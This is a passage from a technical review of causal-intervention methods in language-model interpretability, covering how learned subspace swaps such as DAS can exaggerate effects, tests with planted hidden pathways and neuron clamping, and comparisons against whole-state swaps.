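In the toy network, this is a matter of description. Makelov and colleagues show that if we rotate the coordinates, $v$ takes over the role of unit 3. Wu and colleagues make a similar point by rewriting the network's output as

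$$y = x - x + x$$

Here the first term comes from the component along $v$ and the second from the component along $(-1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. On this description, units 1 and 2 contain two features that both carry the input but cancel out. A swap along $v$ changes only one of them.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain features that cancel in this way, but think it unlikely. Strong features that almost exactly cancel should be rare, and the result with random weights suggests that such directions arise from linear algebra rather than from anything the model has learned. The boundary around a transformer's MLP is also less arbitrary than the one around units 1 and 2, because the MLP is a separate computation and the residual stream carries the signal past it. A rotation that made the learned direction the main route would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual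 stream.

The choice of description matters little for the natural-use claim, because if the features cancel on every unedited input, the MLP as a whole still doesn't carry the order of the names to the output. The control claim is true under either description.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The learned swap flipped only 4% of answers in the MLP, compared with about 70% in the residual stream, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fractional reduction in logit difference can look impressive even when the model's probabilities barely change. For example, if a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

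In GPT-2, however, the original logit difference averaged about 3.5, making the right name roughly 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The reply's own results also suggest that accuracy can miss real contributions. Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 attention head separately, and none flipped any answers. Yet Wang and colleagues had identified two of these heads as sources of the signal. When several components contribute to an answer, changing one may weaken the answer without reversing it.

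The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction shows only that the model can be made to return the source's answer. They add that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences were new.

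Atticus Geiger, first author of the DAS paper, signed the reply and joined Makelov and colleagues as a co-author of the published version of their paper. That version adds that the effect seems strongest when a learned swap overfits a small dataset.

Makelov and colleagues recommend learning directions in the residual stream because no connection bypasses it at the edited token. In their checks, the residual-stream direction they learned had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, and removing the part that those heads ignore reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this direction also has a larger effect than copying the whole state.

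Later studies often cite this recommendation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) notes that the illusion is not a direct counterexample to its tests because they edit the residual stream, but it doesn't claim that the tests identify the mechanism in general. As a further defence, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, instead of those whose swaps have the largest effects. Combining values from different inputs should then produce fewer unnatural states.

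### Planting hidden pathways

It is hard to prove that a swap has worked through the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true mechanism behind most of a language model's answers. Liu and Chen solved this problem in September 2026 by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, all in the residual stream. In one task the models chose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", and in the other they chose "is" or "are" after prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet".

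Each pathway starts with units placed two or four layers after the edited site. A unit measures the final token's state $x$ along one direction $u$ and computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of the task's prompts. The unit stays at 0 on these prompts, so the model's answers don't change, but an edit that pushes $u \cdot x$ above $b$ activates the unit. Half of the units respond to directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an edit can activate them by pushing the state beyond its natural range along those directions. The others respond to directions along which natural states hardly vary, as unit 2 does in the toy network.

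There are four families of pathway, which differ in how the units affect the output:

- Silent pathways use new units that write to the residual stream themselves.
- Hijack pathways add to the activation of one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same push over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

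The first three families push individual neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen call these families unit-visible because one can detect them by looking at neurons one at a time.

Liu and Chen label an edit by running it twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. Suppose a swap into a king prompt gives a logit difference of +3, so the model outputs "she". If switching the pathways off changes this to −1, the output returns to "he", and the swap is a wrong-mechanism success. If it changes to +1, the output is still "she", but the pathways supplied 2 of the 3 units. Liu and Chen call such an edit pathway-dominated because more than half of the margin came from the pathways.

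### Why distance fails

With these labels, one can check whether the distance between an edited state and natural states reveals that a swap succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The score is AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, worse than guessing in every model, and never exceeded 0.62 on the agreement task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can flip an answer with a small change to the state, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. More elaborate measures at the edited site were inconsistent. For example, the procedure from Grant and colleagues, which adds an edit's unusual part to other natural states, scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

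Distance measures also flag harmless edits. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold so that it caught 90% of the harmful edits. At those thresholds, the three distance measures also flagged at least 93% of the edits that had no effect on later computation.

### Clamping what comes after the edit

Liu and Chen propose a test called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which examines the neurons after the edited site and doesn't need to know where a pathway is. For a swap that turns "he" into "she", it works like this:

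1. Run the model on ordinary prompts that lead to "she". For each MLP neuron after the site, record its range of values at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Perform the swap and record the logit difference, $z$.
3. Perform the swap again, but move any neuron outside its recorded range to the nearest value within it. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values. Record the new logit difference, $z_{\text{clamped}}$.
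4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on ordinary prompts:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(z)\,(z - z_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |z| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}$$

Suppose the swap gives a margin of +3, clamping reduces it to −1, and the typical margin is 4. The HPC is then (3 − (−1))/4 = 1, which means that the part of the swap's effect that depended on unusual activity was as large as the model's typical margin. If no neuron left its range, clamping changes nothing and the HPC is 0.

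In the four-coordinate network by Grant and colleagues, clamping distinguishes the two edits that could not be told apart by distance. The silent unit $u_3$ is always 0 on natural inputs in class A, so clamping removes its contribution and reverses the decision that depended on it. The other edit sets $u_1$ to 0.25, a value that occurs naturally in class A, so clamping does not change that decision.

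The table gives the range of scores across the four models on the pronoun task. For the last column, the test first moves each layer's activity towards combinations seen in similar natural runs, then clamps individual neurons.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | HPC | HPC with natural combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
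| Distributed | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| In-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

The good results for the first three families follow partly from how the test is set up. These pathways work by pushing neurons out of range, and HPC moves them back into range. For the silent family, clamping comes close to switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen define the right label. They therefore treat these families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test.

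Ordinary HPC does poorly on that test. Considering combinations raises the score to 0.85 on Pythia-1.4B and 0.73 on Pythia-6.9B, but Qwen2.5-7B stays at 0.48, no better than guessing. Results for a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, so only averages over many configurations are informative.

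### Which route does a learned swap take?

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. DAS was free to use either the planted route or the model's own mechanism. The table shows the percentage of its successful swaps that were pathway-dominated:

| Model | Pronouns, unit-visible | Pronouns, in-range | Agreement, unit-visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
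| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

On the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of the successes relied mainly on unit-visible pathways. The DAS loss falls when the model gives the right answer, whatever the route, so gradient descent finds the easiest one. Liu and Chen suggest that DAS used these pathways less for agreement because the natural signal is strong there, especially in GPT-2.

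These edits were all in the residual stream, so editing there doesn't guarantee that a learned swap avoids hidden pathways. But the percentages don't measure how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful and put them where an edit could reach them. An unmodified model may have nothing comparable.

A restricted version of DAS had to avoid both the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which natural states vary most. If the model's own signal lies in those directions, restricted DAS should fail. On pronouns with unit-visible pathways, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. The successes therefore came mostly from a route that ordinary prompts never activate, though a success rate of 26% could be mistaken for evidence of a second, weaker representation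 of gender.

One remedy is to train the swap with a penalty on unusual activity in the layers after the edit, whereas the counterfactual latent loss penalises distance at the edited site. Liu and Chen added a term to the DAS loss that penalises the later MLP layers for departing from their usual patterns for the intended answer. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task with unit-visible pathways, the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the pathway-dominated share of the successes fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. DAS could therefore find the model's own mechanism when the loss discouraged the shortcut.

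The penalty made restricted DAS succeed less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. When an optimiser can't use the genuine signal, a penalty on the alternatives may not stop it from using one of them. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways, adding indirect object identification as a third task for some of them. They measured the share of successful edits with an HPC above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical margin. In every model and task, this share was zero for whole-state swaps and at most 0.8% for mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS.

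Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when it had to avoid just two directions: the one it normally finds and one of the main directions of variation. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that models spread features over many directions, since blocking a few need not remove a feature.

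Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. About 30% of the restricted successes on agreement had an HPC above 1 (49 of 154 when DAS had to avoid one main direction of variation, and 47 of 155 when it had to avoid four). On pronouns, the share was 12% to 14%, although this was only 18 successes in total. All of these cases came from edits at the final token in layer 20, where whole-state swaps produced none. The edits pushed ordinary neurons beyond their usual values and didn't involve normally silent ones.

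These are only possible cases of a wrong mechanism, because there is no planted pathway to switch off to check them. Clamping may also exaggerate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself. Still, a researcher who found a direction this way in Qwen2.5-7B would have good reason to examine it before claiming that the model uses it.

The low rates elsewhere could partly reflect successes that the test misses. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to models with planted pathways, where they knew which successes used the wrong mechanism. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways, including none of the 509 in Qwen2.5-7B on pronouns. A rate near zero in an unmodified model is therefore good evidence that swaps don't depend on MLP neurons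 leaving their usual ranges, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values. The test also clamps neurons only at the final token, so it could miss a hidden route through an attention head or an earlier word.

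## Comparing a learned swap with a copy of the whole state

A simpler check, which doesn't depend on where a hidden route runs, is to repeat the swap at the same site but copy the whole state. Many papers report this swap as a baseline, and it often changes the output less than the learned swap. For example, Arora and colleagues measure how far a swap moves the logit difference towards the source's answer on CausalGym's tasks. In the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, they report an average score of 5.82 for the learned swap (DAS) and 2.44 for copying the whole state.

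It is puzzling that a learned swap can have a larger effect than a whole-state swap, which also copies the component along the learned direction. Researchers usually treat a larger effect as stronger evidence, and Arora and colleagues conclude that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz argued that the extra effect comes largely from the training objective, not from the network.

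The proposed reference for every learned swap is a whole-state swap at the same site. The whole-state swap involves no training, so no training objective can have inflated its effect.

Copying the whole readout, which is the state at the final position after the last layer, changes the logit difference by exactly as much as replacing the input does. This change is the total effect, $T$, which is 9 for the king and queen prompts. At most other sites, the other positions still hold states from the base run, so researchers don't know the whole-state effect in advance and have to measure it.

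### How a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference $z$, which gives the rate at which $z$ rises with each number in the state. To first order, moving the state by a small vector $v$ changes $z$ by $w \cdot v$. A subspace swap moves the state by $PP^{\top}\Delta$ and leaves out the rest of $\Delta$, so

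$$\underbrace{w\cdot\Delta}_{\text{whole}} \;=\; \underbrace{w\cdot PP^{\top}\Delta}_{\text{part}} \;+\; \underbrace{w\cdot(I-PP^{\top})\Delta}_{\text{rest}}$$

The effects of the two perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. The learned part can exceed the whole only if the rest has a negative effect, meaning that it would pull the output back towards the base run's answer. For a single direction $d$, the effect is

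$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions. Let the inputs change only the first coordinate, $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and let the output respond equally to both, $w = (1, 1)$. The whole-state swap has an effect of 1, as does a swap along (1, 0). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, at $d = (0.924, 0.383)$:

| What the swap copies | Change in the state | Effect on $z$ |
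|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The component along $d$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The learned swap moves the state a shorter distance than the whole-state swap, but it has a larger effect because it raises the second coordinate, which has the same value for both inputs. The rest of the whole-state swap has a negative effect only because it lowers that coordinate again, so no separate mechanism in the network opposes the concept.

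The same thing can happen with the king and queen states, where $\Delta = (5, 0)$ and $w = (1.8, 1.5)$. Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) raises $z$ by about 10.4, from −4 to 6.4, although $z$ is only 5 on the queen prompt. Optimising for a larger $z$ would favour this direction over (1, 0), which copies exactly the difference between the two runs.

The size of the possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$:

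$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This ratio is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 1.207 when they are 45 degrees apart and 3.38 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees the whole-state swap has no effect, but a swap along a single direction can still have one, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

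A learned direction has to work for many pairs of prompts at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore average over pairs to get a matrix

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^{\top} + \Delta w^{\top}\big]$$

To first order, the average effect of a swap along $d$ is $d^{\top}Md$, so the largest possible effect is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. The average effect of the whole-state swap is the trace of $M$, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. Researchers can compute both before training anything.

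With several pairs, swapping along the best single direction doesn't always have a larger effect than copying the whole state. For example, one pair might differ only in the first coordinate, with the output responding only to that coordinate, while for another pair the same is true of the second coordinate. A single direction then achieves at most half of the average effect of copying the whole state. Something similar happened in the experiments when the answer could be any of twenty names.

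### Changing only the loss

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 90% after the queen prompt. Copying the whole readout also gives 90%, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.105. A direction that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of only 0.010, so DAS favours it even though the model never assigns a probability that high. A squared-error loss with target $T$ penalises overshooting as much as undershooting.

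Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these losses on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from six published sources and included CausalGym's grammar tasks, facts about cities, movie reviews and indirect object identification. For each task and model, they used each loss to train single directions at the readout, starting from the same random directions.

A separate search found a direction whose effect reliably exceeded $T$ in 1,124 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. DAS with cross-entropy also exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of those 1,124 cases. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. With the squared-error loss, effects differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%.

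The exceptions fit this explanation. In 27 of the 28 cases where cross-entropy did not exceed $T$, the base run's answer was "ever", which typically had a probability below 1% already. Lowering its logit further would raise the logit difference but hardly reduce the loss that DAS was trained to minimize.

On tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median measured angle was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula allows swapping a single direction to have up to about 3.3 times the effect of copying the whole state. Angles measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which compresses its final logits and so makes the first-order approximation less accurate.

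Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's number-agreement tasks so that only the number changes between base and source, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of task and model. In the original tasks, the base might be about a minister and the source about senators, so the noun changes along with its number. The rest of the state could then contain a real feature that works against the concept. If the change of noun favoured a singular verb, swapping a direction for number alone would rightly have a larger effect than copying the whole state. However, changing only the noun had no effect on average.

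Overfitting alone doesn't explain the excess either, because DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 models tested on new sentence templates for indirect object identification with two names. Copying up to 64 learned directions did not remove the excess. However, when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction from the training sentences, or came from a different sentiment template, both DAS and the best direction found in training often failed to exceed $T$.

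### Sites inside the network

In the six smallest models, Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared the swaps at 18,221 earlier sites and readouts where changing the input could have an effect. Each site was the last token of one part of a sentence, such as its subject, at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of them. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a learned swap's effect inflated if it exceeds the whole-state swap's effect at the same site.

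This comparison could understate the effect of the whole-state swap, because some sites matter only in combination with others. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured how much each site adds when swapped together with another part of the sentence at the same layer. They used whichever was larger on the training pairs, this added effect or the site's effect alone, and called it the site's effect in its best context. DAS still exceeded this stricter reference at 15,998 sites, and 51% to 64% of its summed effect was above the reference.

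DAS had a significant positive effect at 4,300 sites where the whole-state swap had none, even in its best context. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these effects off-route. Most were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$, but one in ten was above 0.43 $T$. A map of successful learned swaps would mark all these sites as places where the concept matters, though on the tested inputs they contribute little or nothing to the model's answer. Off-route effects resemble the hidden pathways of Grant and colleagues, but they arise without being planted, in ordinary models on ordinary tasks.

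The excess over the whole-state swap also depends on the training target. A squared-error loss aimed at $T$ still gave effects a median of 0.09 $T$ above the whole-state swap, close to the 0.11 $T$ for cross-entropy. Training towards $T$ rewards a swap at one site for producing the full effect of the input, even if the model sends only a tenth of that effect through the site. When Tanyel and Ayvaz aimed the same loss at the effect of the whole-state swap at that site, the excess almost disappeared.

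Untrained directions also behaved as the theory predicts. With indirect object identification excluded, the summed effect of swaps along the mean difference between states was 0.88 times that of the whole-state swaps. The ratio was 0.93 for swaps along the average gradient, but 2.11 for swaps along the direction halfway between the two. Whether swaps have a larger effect than whole-state swaps therefore depends on the direction, and training with cross-entropy tends to find one that produces a larger effect.

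### The role of attention

A site before the final position can affect the answer only if attention heads carry its information to later words. Each head gives every earlier word a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Both the score and the information carried depend on the state at that word, so a swap can change how much attention the word receives.

Small attention weights can grow quickly as the score rises. For example, raising a word's score by 3.9 increases its weight from 2% to about half. In the first layer that reads the edited state, let $a$ be the gradient of the score with respect to that state. To first order, the whole-state swap changes the score by $a\cdot\Delta$, while a swap along $d$ changes it by $(a\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. A swap along a learned direction can therefore increase the attention to a word even if $a\cdot\Delta$ is zero, in which case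 copying the whole state would leave the attention nearly unchanged.

To measure this effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps while holding all later attention weights at their values in the base run. The summed effect fell by 10% for whole-state swaps and by 39% for DAS swaps. The amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state effect fell by 58%. At off-route sites, the DAS effect fell by 75%.

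One of their examples is the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which they paired with a negative version and ran through Qwen2.5-0.5B. The base answer is "great" and the source answer is "terrible". The learned swap at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.86 $T$ on average over similar reviews, but by only 0.09 $T$ with attention frozen.

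In the training run examined closely, nearly all of the average effect came from swapping negative states into positive reviews, which increased the last word's attention to the verb. Swapping positive states into negative reviews along the same direction reduced that attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 $T$. If the direction simply carried sentiment, both kinds of swap should move the answer substantially.

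Attention explains less of the excess in some tasks than in others. In each model, freezing attention removed a median of 57% to 72% of DAS's effect on tasks about words such as "any" and on long-distance dependencies, but 16% to 26% on agreement. Freezing attention removes none of the effect at the readout, because no attention layer follows it. The excess there comes only from the geometry of the direction.

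### CausalGym's ranking

The whole-state comparison changes what one can conclude from CausalGym's ranking. The benchmark scores each method by taking its effect at the best position in each layer and averaging over layers. DAS ranked first, followed by linear probes and the difference between average states. An appendix lists the scores for copying the whole state, which Arora and colleagues describe as "significantly more expressive" than the ranked methods. Yet the median ratio of DAS's score to the whole-state score ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 across the nine model sizes.

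Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the benchmark's released code, which exchanges the token positions of the base and source. The error affects the 19 of 29 tasks where the sentences can differ in length. They corrected it and reran these tasks on five models. The score for the difference between averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and probes reached 96–100%. DAS still scored higher than every other method, at a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. The simpler methods therefore come closer than DAS to reproducing what the model passes on at a site.

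Better positions don't explain DAS's lead in the ranking. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured whole-state swaps at the positions where DAS did best, and DAS outperformed those swaps by at least as much as its lead in the ranking.

Arora and colleagues had already suspected that DAS benefits from access to the model's outputs during training. They ran control tasks with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she", and subtracted each method's control score from its original score. Before this correction, DAS scored 9.95 in the largest model and the better of two probes scored 3.42. After it, DAS scored 2.48 and the better probe scored 3.79. A control task can show that a method is too flexible across a whole task, while a whole-state swap shows how much of the method's effect at a particular site is excess.

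A case study in CausalGym shows why this comparison is useful. A model can continue "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" with "any", which would be odd if the sentence began with "The". Arora and colleagues used a map of DAS effects in Pythia-1b to infer that the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. Whole-state swaps support this path. But the DAS map also shows strong effects at "No" long after the negation has moved on. From layer 6 to layer 8, DAS at "No" moved the answer by 1.1 to 1.4 $T$, while the whole-state swap moved it by at most 0.06 $T$. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

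### A sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

In another published result, swapping part of the state seems to have a larger effect than swapping all of it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction that carries positive or negative sentiment. On movie reviews in Pythia-1.4b, swapping along the DAS direction produced 109.8% of the change in logit difference between positive and negative reviews. A direction from logistic regression produced 71.1%, and the mean-difference direction produced 73.9%.

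The code swaps the direction at every position of a layer, so copying the whole states would give exactly 100%. But it trains the direction only at the adjective, so training doesn't directly optimize the effect that the score measures. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code with three random starting points, they got an average of 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The published score is therefore consistent with no excess over 100%.

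Repeating the experiment in six other models produced no interval entirely above 100%. Pythia-410m scored 198.8%, with an interval from 91.9% to 271.0%. That interval included 100% only because of a correction for the small number of test prompts, so more prompts might well confirm that the model's score is above 100%.

Tigges and colleagues also found that several methods gave similar directions, which they interpreted as noisy approximations of a single direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the DAS direction and the mean difference had a cosine of 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. But swaps along similar directions can have very different effects. If the gradient is at 80 degrees to the mean change, swapping along a direction 30 degrees from the mean change towards the gradient has about three times the effect of swapping the whole state.

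### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect together with the whole-state effect:

1. Measure the whole-state swap at the same site in its best context, with a confidence interval. At the readout its effect is exactly $T$.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count the excess alone as stronger evidence about the site.
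3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned swap as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case, to find out whether the learned effect depends on changed attention weights. The table gives their results for the movie review, with effects as multiples of $T$:

| Site | Learned swap | Whole-state swap | Ratio | Share of learned effect lost with attention frozen |
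|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |

The whole-state swaps rank "sweet" at layer 8 (0.54) above "cherished" at layer 10 (0.102). Someone who saw only the learned swaps would conclude that "cherished" matters more. The check takes at most five edited runs of the model per test pair, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the best context.

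A benchmark that uses IIA can miss the excess once both swaps give the right answer on every test pair. Before that point, the excess can look like better localisation. DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 sites, and at 8,800 of them its accuracy was also significantly higher. Arad and colleagues report gains over DAS for non-linear methods. These gains could come from finding the variable more precisely or from a larger excess.

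### The right size but the wrong concept

A whole-state swap copies every difference between the inputs, so it shows how much the site passes on but not which concept is responsible. Swapping a direction that carries a stereotype about nurses could have exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, giving a ratio of 1, but it would be wrong to call that direction "gender".

A swap can therefore be faithful to what the site passes on without being selective for one concept. The whole-state swap, the standard of faithfulness here, did badly on the RAVEL benchmark of Huang and colleagues because it isn't selective. A high RAVEL score also doesn't show whether a direction changes the target attribute by more than the model's own computation would.

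A selective direction may also have a smaller effect than the whole state because it leaves out other concepts. If gender contributes 4 units to the change in logit difference and occupation contributes 2, a direction for gender alone should have an effect of 4, not 6. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore don't treat a ratio below 1 as evidence against a method.

In the opposite case, their check can give the wrong result. Suppose the source is a female surgeon, and gender adds 4 units towards "she" while a stereotype about surgeons subtracts 1. The whole-state effect is 3, so a perfect gender direction has a ratio of 1.33 even though its effect isn't inflated. At the second step, we would wrongly attribute the high ratio to the training objective. Better-matched prompts avoid this, as in the agreement tasks where only grammatical number changed, but for many concepts it is hard to change one feature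 and nothing else.

A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the learned swap works through the right mechanism either. The misleading direction in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues has exactly that ratio. A direction trained to match the whole-state effect would also pass the check almost by construction.

Copying the whole state, the reference for a learned swap, can also create an unnatural mix of source and base states. In Pythia-410m, copying the complete states at the adjective and the verb of a movie review moved the answer by about 120% of $T$ at two layers. The mixed run therefore went further than the source run, even though no learned direction was involved.

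## Evidence from outside the successful swap

A successful swap, whether it is learned or replaces the whole state, doesn't establish that the model uses the concept without intervention, or that the swapped activations represent that particular concept. Researchers need other evidence for both claims, and the unedited runs are the obvious place to start.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

If a model usually gets pronouns right, any state that contains the subject's gender will correlate with the pronoun, whether or not the model uses that state. The correlation is better evidence of use when the subject's true gender stays the same. For example, a model might write "she" after some sentences about female surgeons and "he" after others. If the component along the swapped direction has a value typical of male subjects mainly in the sentences that lead to "he", it varies with the model's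 answer and not only with the subject's true gender.

Neuroscientists have a similar measure called choice probability. An animal judges the same ambiguous stimulus many times, and the researchers check whether a neuron's activity predicts the choice on each trial. *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* (2013) points out that the stimulus can't explain such a correlation, because it is the same on every trial. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) combines this idea with decoding to define "intersection information", which counts information about the stimulus only if it also informs the choice.

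The test is harder to run on a language model because the same prompt always produces the same state. Researchers therefore have to compare different sentences, which differ in more than whether the model makes a mistake. A stereotyped word might push the state towards "male" and, through a separate mechanism, the pronoun towards "he". The choice of site also matters, because after the last layer the state at the final position determines the answer and so predicts every mistake regardless of what it represents.

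Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a large test of this kind from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The paper used DAS to locate the variables of known algorithms in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It then trained probes to predict from unedited states whether the model's answer was right, using the located subspace for some probes and the rest of the state for others. On prompts altered with typos, other languages or new templates, the probes on the located subspace had an average AUROC of 0.78 over ten settings, compared with 0.68 for the others, and did better in seven of the ten. Another method predicted correctness even better by copying the state from a new input into runs that the model had got right, but this is another swap and so adds less independent evidence.

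Some early-layer sites had very high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right. The model can therefore use a state that doesn't predict its errors, if those errors arise later in the computation.

Several other studies find the correct value still present in a model's activations when its answer is wrong. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), seven models counted the items in a list. On their wrong answers, a probe on the last layer recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common count. A probe for the number the model actually wrote was right only 40% to 76% of the time. The 40% to 76% range must understate what the last layer's state contains, because the model computes at least the first token of its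 answer from that state.

On one task, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports recovering the correct answer for 74% of errors, where chance is about 2%. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a weaker effect, with a median of 29% against a baseline of 12.5%. A probe might also compute the right answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing layers. A probe that did the addition should succeed wherever the two numbers are readable, but probes recovered the true sum accurately only in deeper layers.

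As with the surgeon whom a model wrongly calls "he", the model may make the mistake after such a state, or its answer may not depend on that state. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found a different pattern in problems that require adding two recalled numbers. The numbers were usually readable even when the answer was wrong, but the sum appeared 10 to 16 times more often when the answer was right. We would expect this if the model uses the sum to reach its answer, but also if the sum only records the answer the model is about to give.

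Error prediction supports the natural-use claim if a swap has already shown control. It supports the identity claim only if the sentences also distinguish between the rival concepts.

### Controls that ought to fail

A flexible training procedure can produce a working swap even when the model does not use the concept. Researchers find out how often this happens by repeating the procedure in a case where it should fail.

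CausalGym's control tasks replace the correct answers with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" instead of "he". After subtracting the control score, Arora and colleagues found that DAS keeps a small lead over probes in the three smallest Pythia models, though at 70 million parameters it leads by only 2.87 to 2.86. Probes lead from 160 million parameters upwards. DAS also found effects in a model before its training had begun.

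In this control, the sentences still differ in gender, and only the link between gender and the output word is arbitrary. The swap therefore still depends on something that separates the two groups. The control tests whether training can teach the model to map gender to an arbitrary word, which is relevant to whether the model naturally uses gender. Testing whether a direction is related to the concept at all requires scrambling the concept's labels instead.

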